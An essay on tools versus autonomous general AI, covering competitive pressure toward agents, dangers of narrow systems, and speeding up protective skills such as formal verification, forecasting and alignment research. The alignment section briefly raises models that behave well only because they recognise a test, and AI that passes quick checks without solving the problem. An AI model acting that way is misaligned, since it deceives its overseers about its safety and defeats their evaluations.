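If a person accounts for half the time a task takes, speeding up the machine can at most double the overall speed. A trading firm that keeps people in the loop will lose to one that does not. People may also stop contributing anything useful. In "advanced chess", where players may consult engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

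The second part is about learning. A system that can act can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a hard case and when to look something up. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting the moves in human games, and became superhuman only when it played against itself and could try moves that people had not tried. Gwern adds a proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and it concerns performance, not safety.

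Gwern's argument is about autonomy, which is separate from generality. AlphaGo chose its own actions in self-play but was still completely narrow. The essay therefore undermines proposals to restrict AI to giving advice more than proposals to build specialists. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to make their models more agentic because customers want it and it makes business sense. Similar commercial pressure also favours generality, because a company can sell one broad model to almost everyone.

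Drexler thinks the pressure is weaker for the decisions that matter most. A commander may have to hand split-second choices to a machine, but strategic decisions allow time for people to weigh the machine's advice, and giving up control of them is much riskier. Aguirre has the stronger reply, because his proposal does not depend on the market. He wants caps on computing power and strict legal liability for developers whose systems combine all three properties, so that tools become the cheaper choice. This answers the economic objection if governments can agree on the rules and enforce them, which would be hard.

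### Narrow and dangerous

A specialist system can do serious harm within its field. Aguirre worries that AI tools could give many more people the abilities of a team of weapons chemists, and that companies will use AI to manipulate their customers. Neither requires AGI. Gwern also warns that a tool trained on routine cases may behave absurdly outside them, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so leave no examples for the tool to learn from. The Go engine KataGo's failure to recognize surrounded rings of stones is a harmless example.

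The best argument for specialist systems is that their dangers are easier to anticipate. A protein model might help someone design a harmful molecule, but it cannot order the materials or conceal the purchase. Its developer knows which kind of misuse to look for and can restrict access accordingly. This advantage is weaker when a general agent can run the specialist system, as language models already do with protein software. The agent can supply the planning that the specialist system lacks, so regulators would have to consider the combination as well as its parts.

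### Advancing protective skills first

Developers could also build general systems but try to develop certain skills early. In 2025, the research organisation Forethought argued for this in its work on AI tools for existential security, or protection against catastrophes such as human extinction. It suggested speeding up tools that help people foresee dangers, reach agreements and deal with particular risks. A small head start could matter if it put a defence in place before the threat arrived. Developers might gain this head start by collecting data for a useful skill, devising ways to grade it or devoting more computing power to it.

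AlphaFold and the Go programs succeeded at tasks with a fixed format, plentiful data and an easy way to check results. Three skills that could make AI safer meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Skill | Fixed format | Plentiful data | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal software verification | Yes, once someone has stated what to prove | Yes, and programs can generate more | Yes |
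| Forecasting | For the answers, but not for the evidence | Limited | Yes, but often late |
| Alignment research | No | No | For some parts |

### Formal software verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as never crashing. A proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. These proofs used to take a great deal of work, about 20 person-years for seL4, a small operating system kernel.

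The format suits a specialist, because the input is a program with a statement to prove and the output is a proof, which a proof checker can easily test. *lf-lean*, from the verification company Theorem, shows how developers can get enough data. Theorem built software that takes code in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean, and automatically generates the statement that any correct translation must satisfy. The software then grades a model's attempts against that statement. AI models by themselves produced verified Lean translations of 97 per cent of 1,276 statements from a textbook. People solved six very hard ones in about two days of work, and the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would otherwise have taken three person-months.

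Translation is a favourable case, since the original code defines what counts as correct. For new software, someone has to decide what the program should do and state it precisely, because a checker will also accept a proof of the wrong property.

Anthropic and Theorem did this kind of work on widely used software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

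EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs about the compiled code of 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data to a library. The proofs show that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the code will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, too many to test. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a particular kind of chip running Linux. They do not cover parts of a library that the test programs do not use, and they do not show that the library gives correct answers.

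This project used Claude, a general-purpose model, so it is not evidence for building a verification specialist, even though verification meets all three conditions. AlphaProof shows that a specialist in formal proof is possible. But Claude could also read unfamiliar code and repair the faults it found, and those skills matter as much here as writing proofs. They could also help an attacker, and Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs. A system that could output only proofs would be less useful for that purpose.

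Developers can develop a particular skill in a general model sooner largely by choosing what work to give the model. Ammann (2026) proposes to do this on a national scale, in a programme for the British research agency ARIA. Ammann argues that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that people's ability to verify that software has fallen behind. The programme aims to make formal verification much faster and to extend it to science and engineering.

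### Forecasting

A forecast has a simple format, consisting of a question, a date and a probability. A common way to grade one is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

Grading a forecast takes little effort, but one result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose a type of event happens 70 per cent of the time, and one forecaster always says 70 per cent while another says 60. Their average scores will be 0.21 and 0.22. Luck affects the scores so much that it would take about 340 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. Answers to questions about the next decade also come too late to use in training.

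A language model could practice forecasting quickly on old questions, but it may have already read what happened. Developers can prevent this by training it only on text written before the event, as with the model that learned only from text published before 1931. That leaves them with less training text. Otherwise, they have to wait for new questions to resolve.

Weather models work as specialist forecasters because each day brings new measurements in the same format. Forecasting wars or epidemics calls for a general-purpose model, because the relevant evidence could be a speech, a shipping record or a scientific paper. The rare disasters that matter most for existential security also provide the fewest training examples, as the strongest storms did for FourCastNet.

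### Alignment research

Alignment researchers try to ensure that AI systems do what their developers intend. Their results can be theories, experiments, training methods or findings that an earlier method fails, so the field has no standard input or output. It also has no archive of solved problems comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

Some parts of this work can be tested quickly. A researcher can remove a subject from a model, retrain the model and measure how much of the subject comes back, and AI could run thousands of variations on that experiment. But there is no quick way to check in advance whether a method that works on today's models will work on more capable ones, which might behave well only because they recognise a test. An AI system trained to score well on the quick tests might learn to pass them without solving the underlying problem.

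One reason to want a specialist system for alignment research is that a general model would be helping to judge whether systems like itself are safe. But alignment research draws on programming, mathematics and an understanding of what people want, so a narrow system is less likely to master it than a more self-contained skill.
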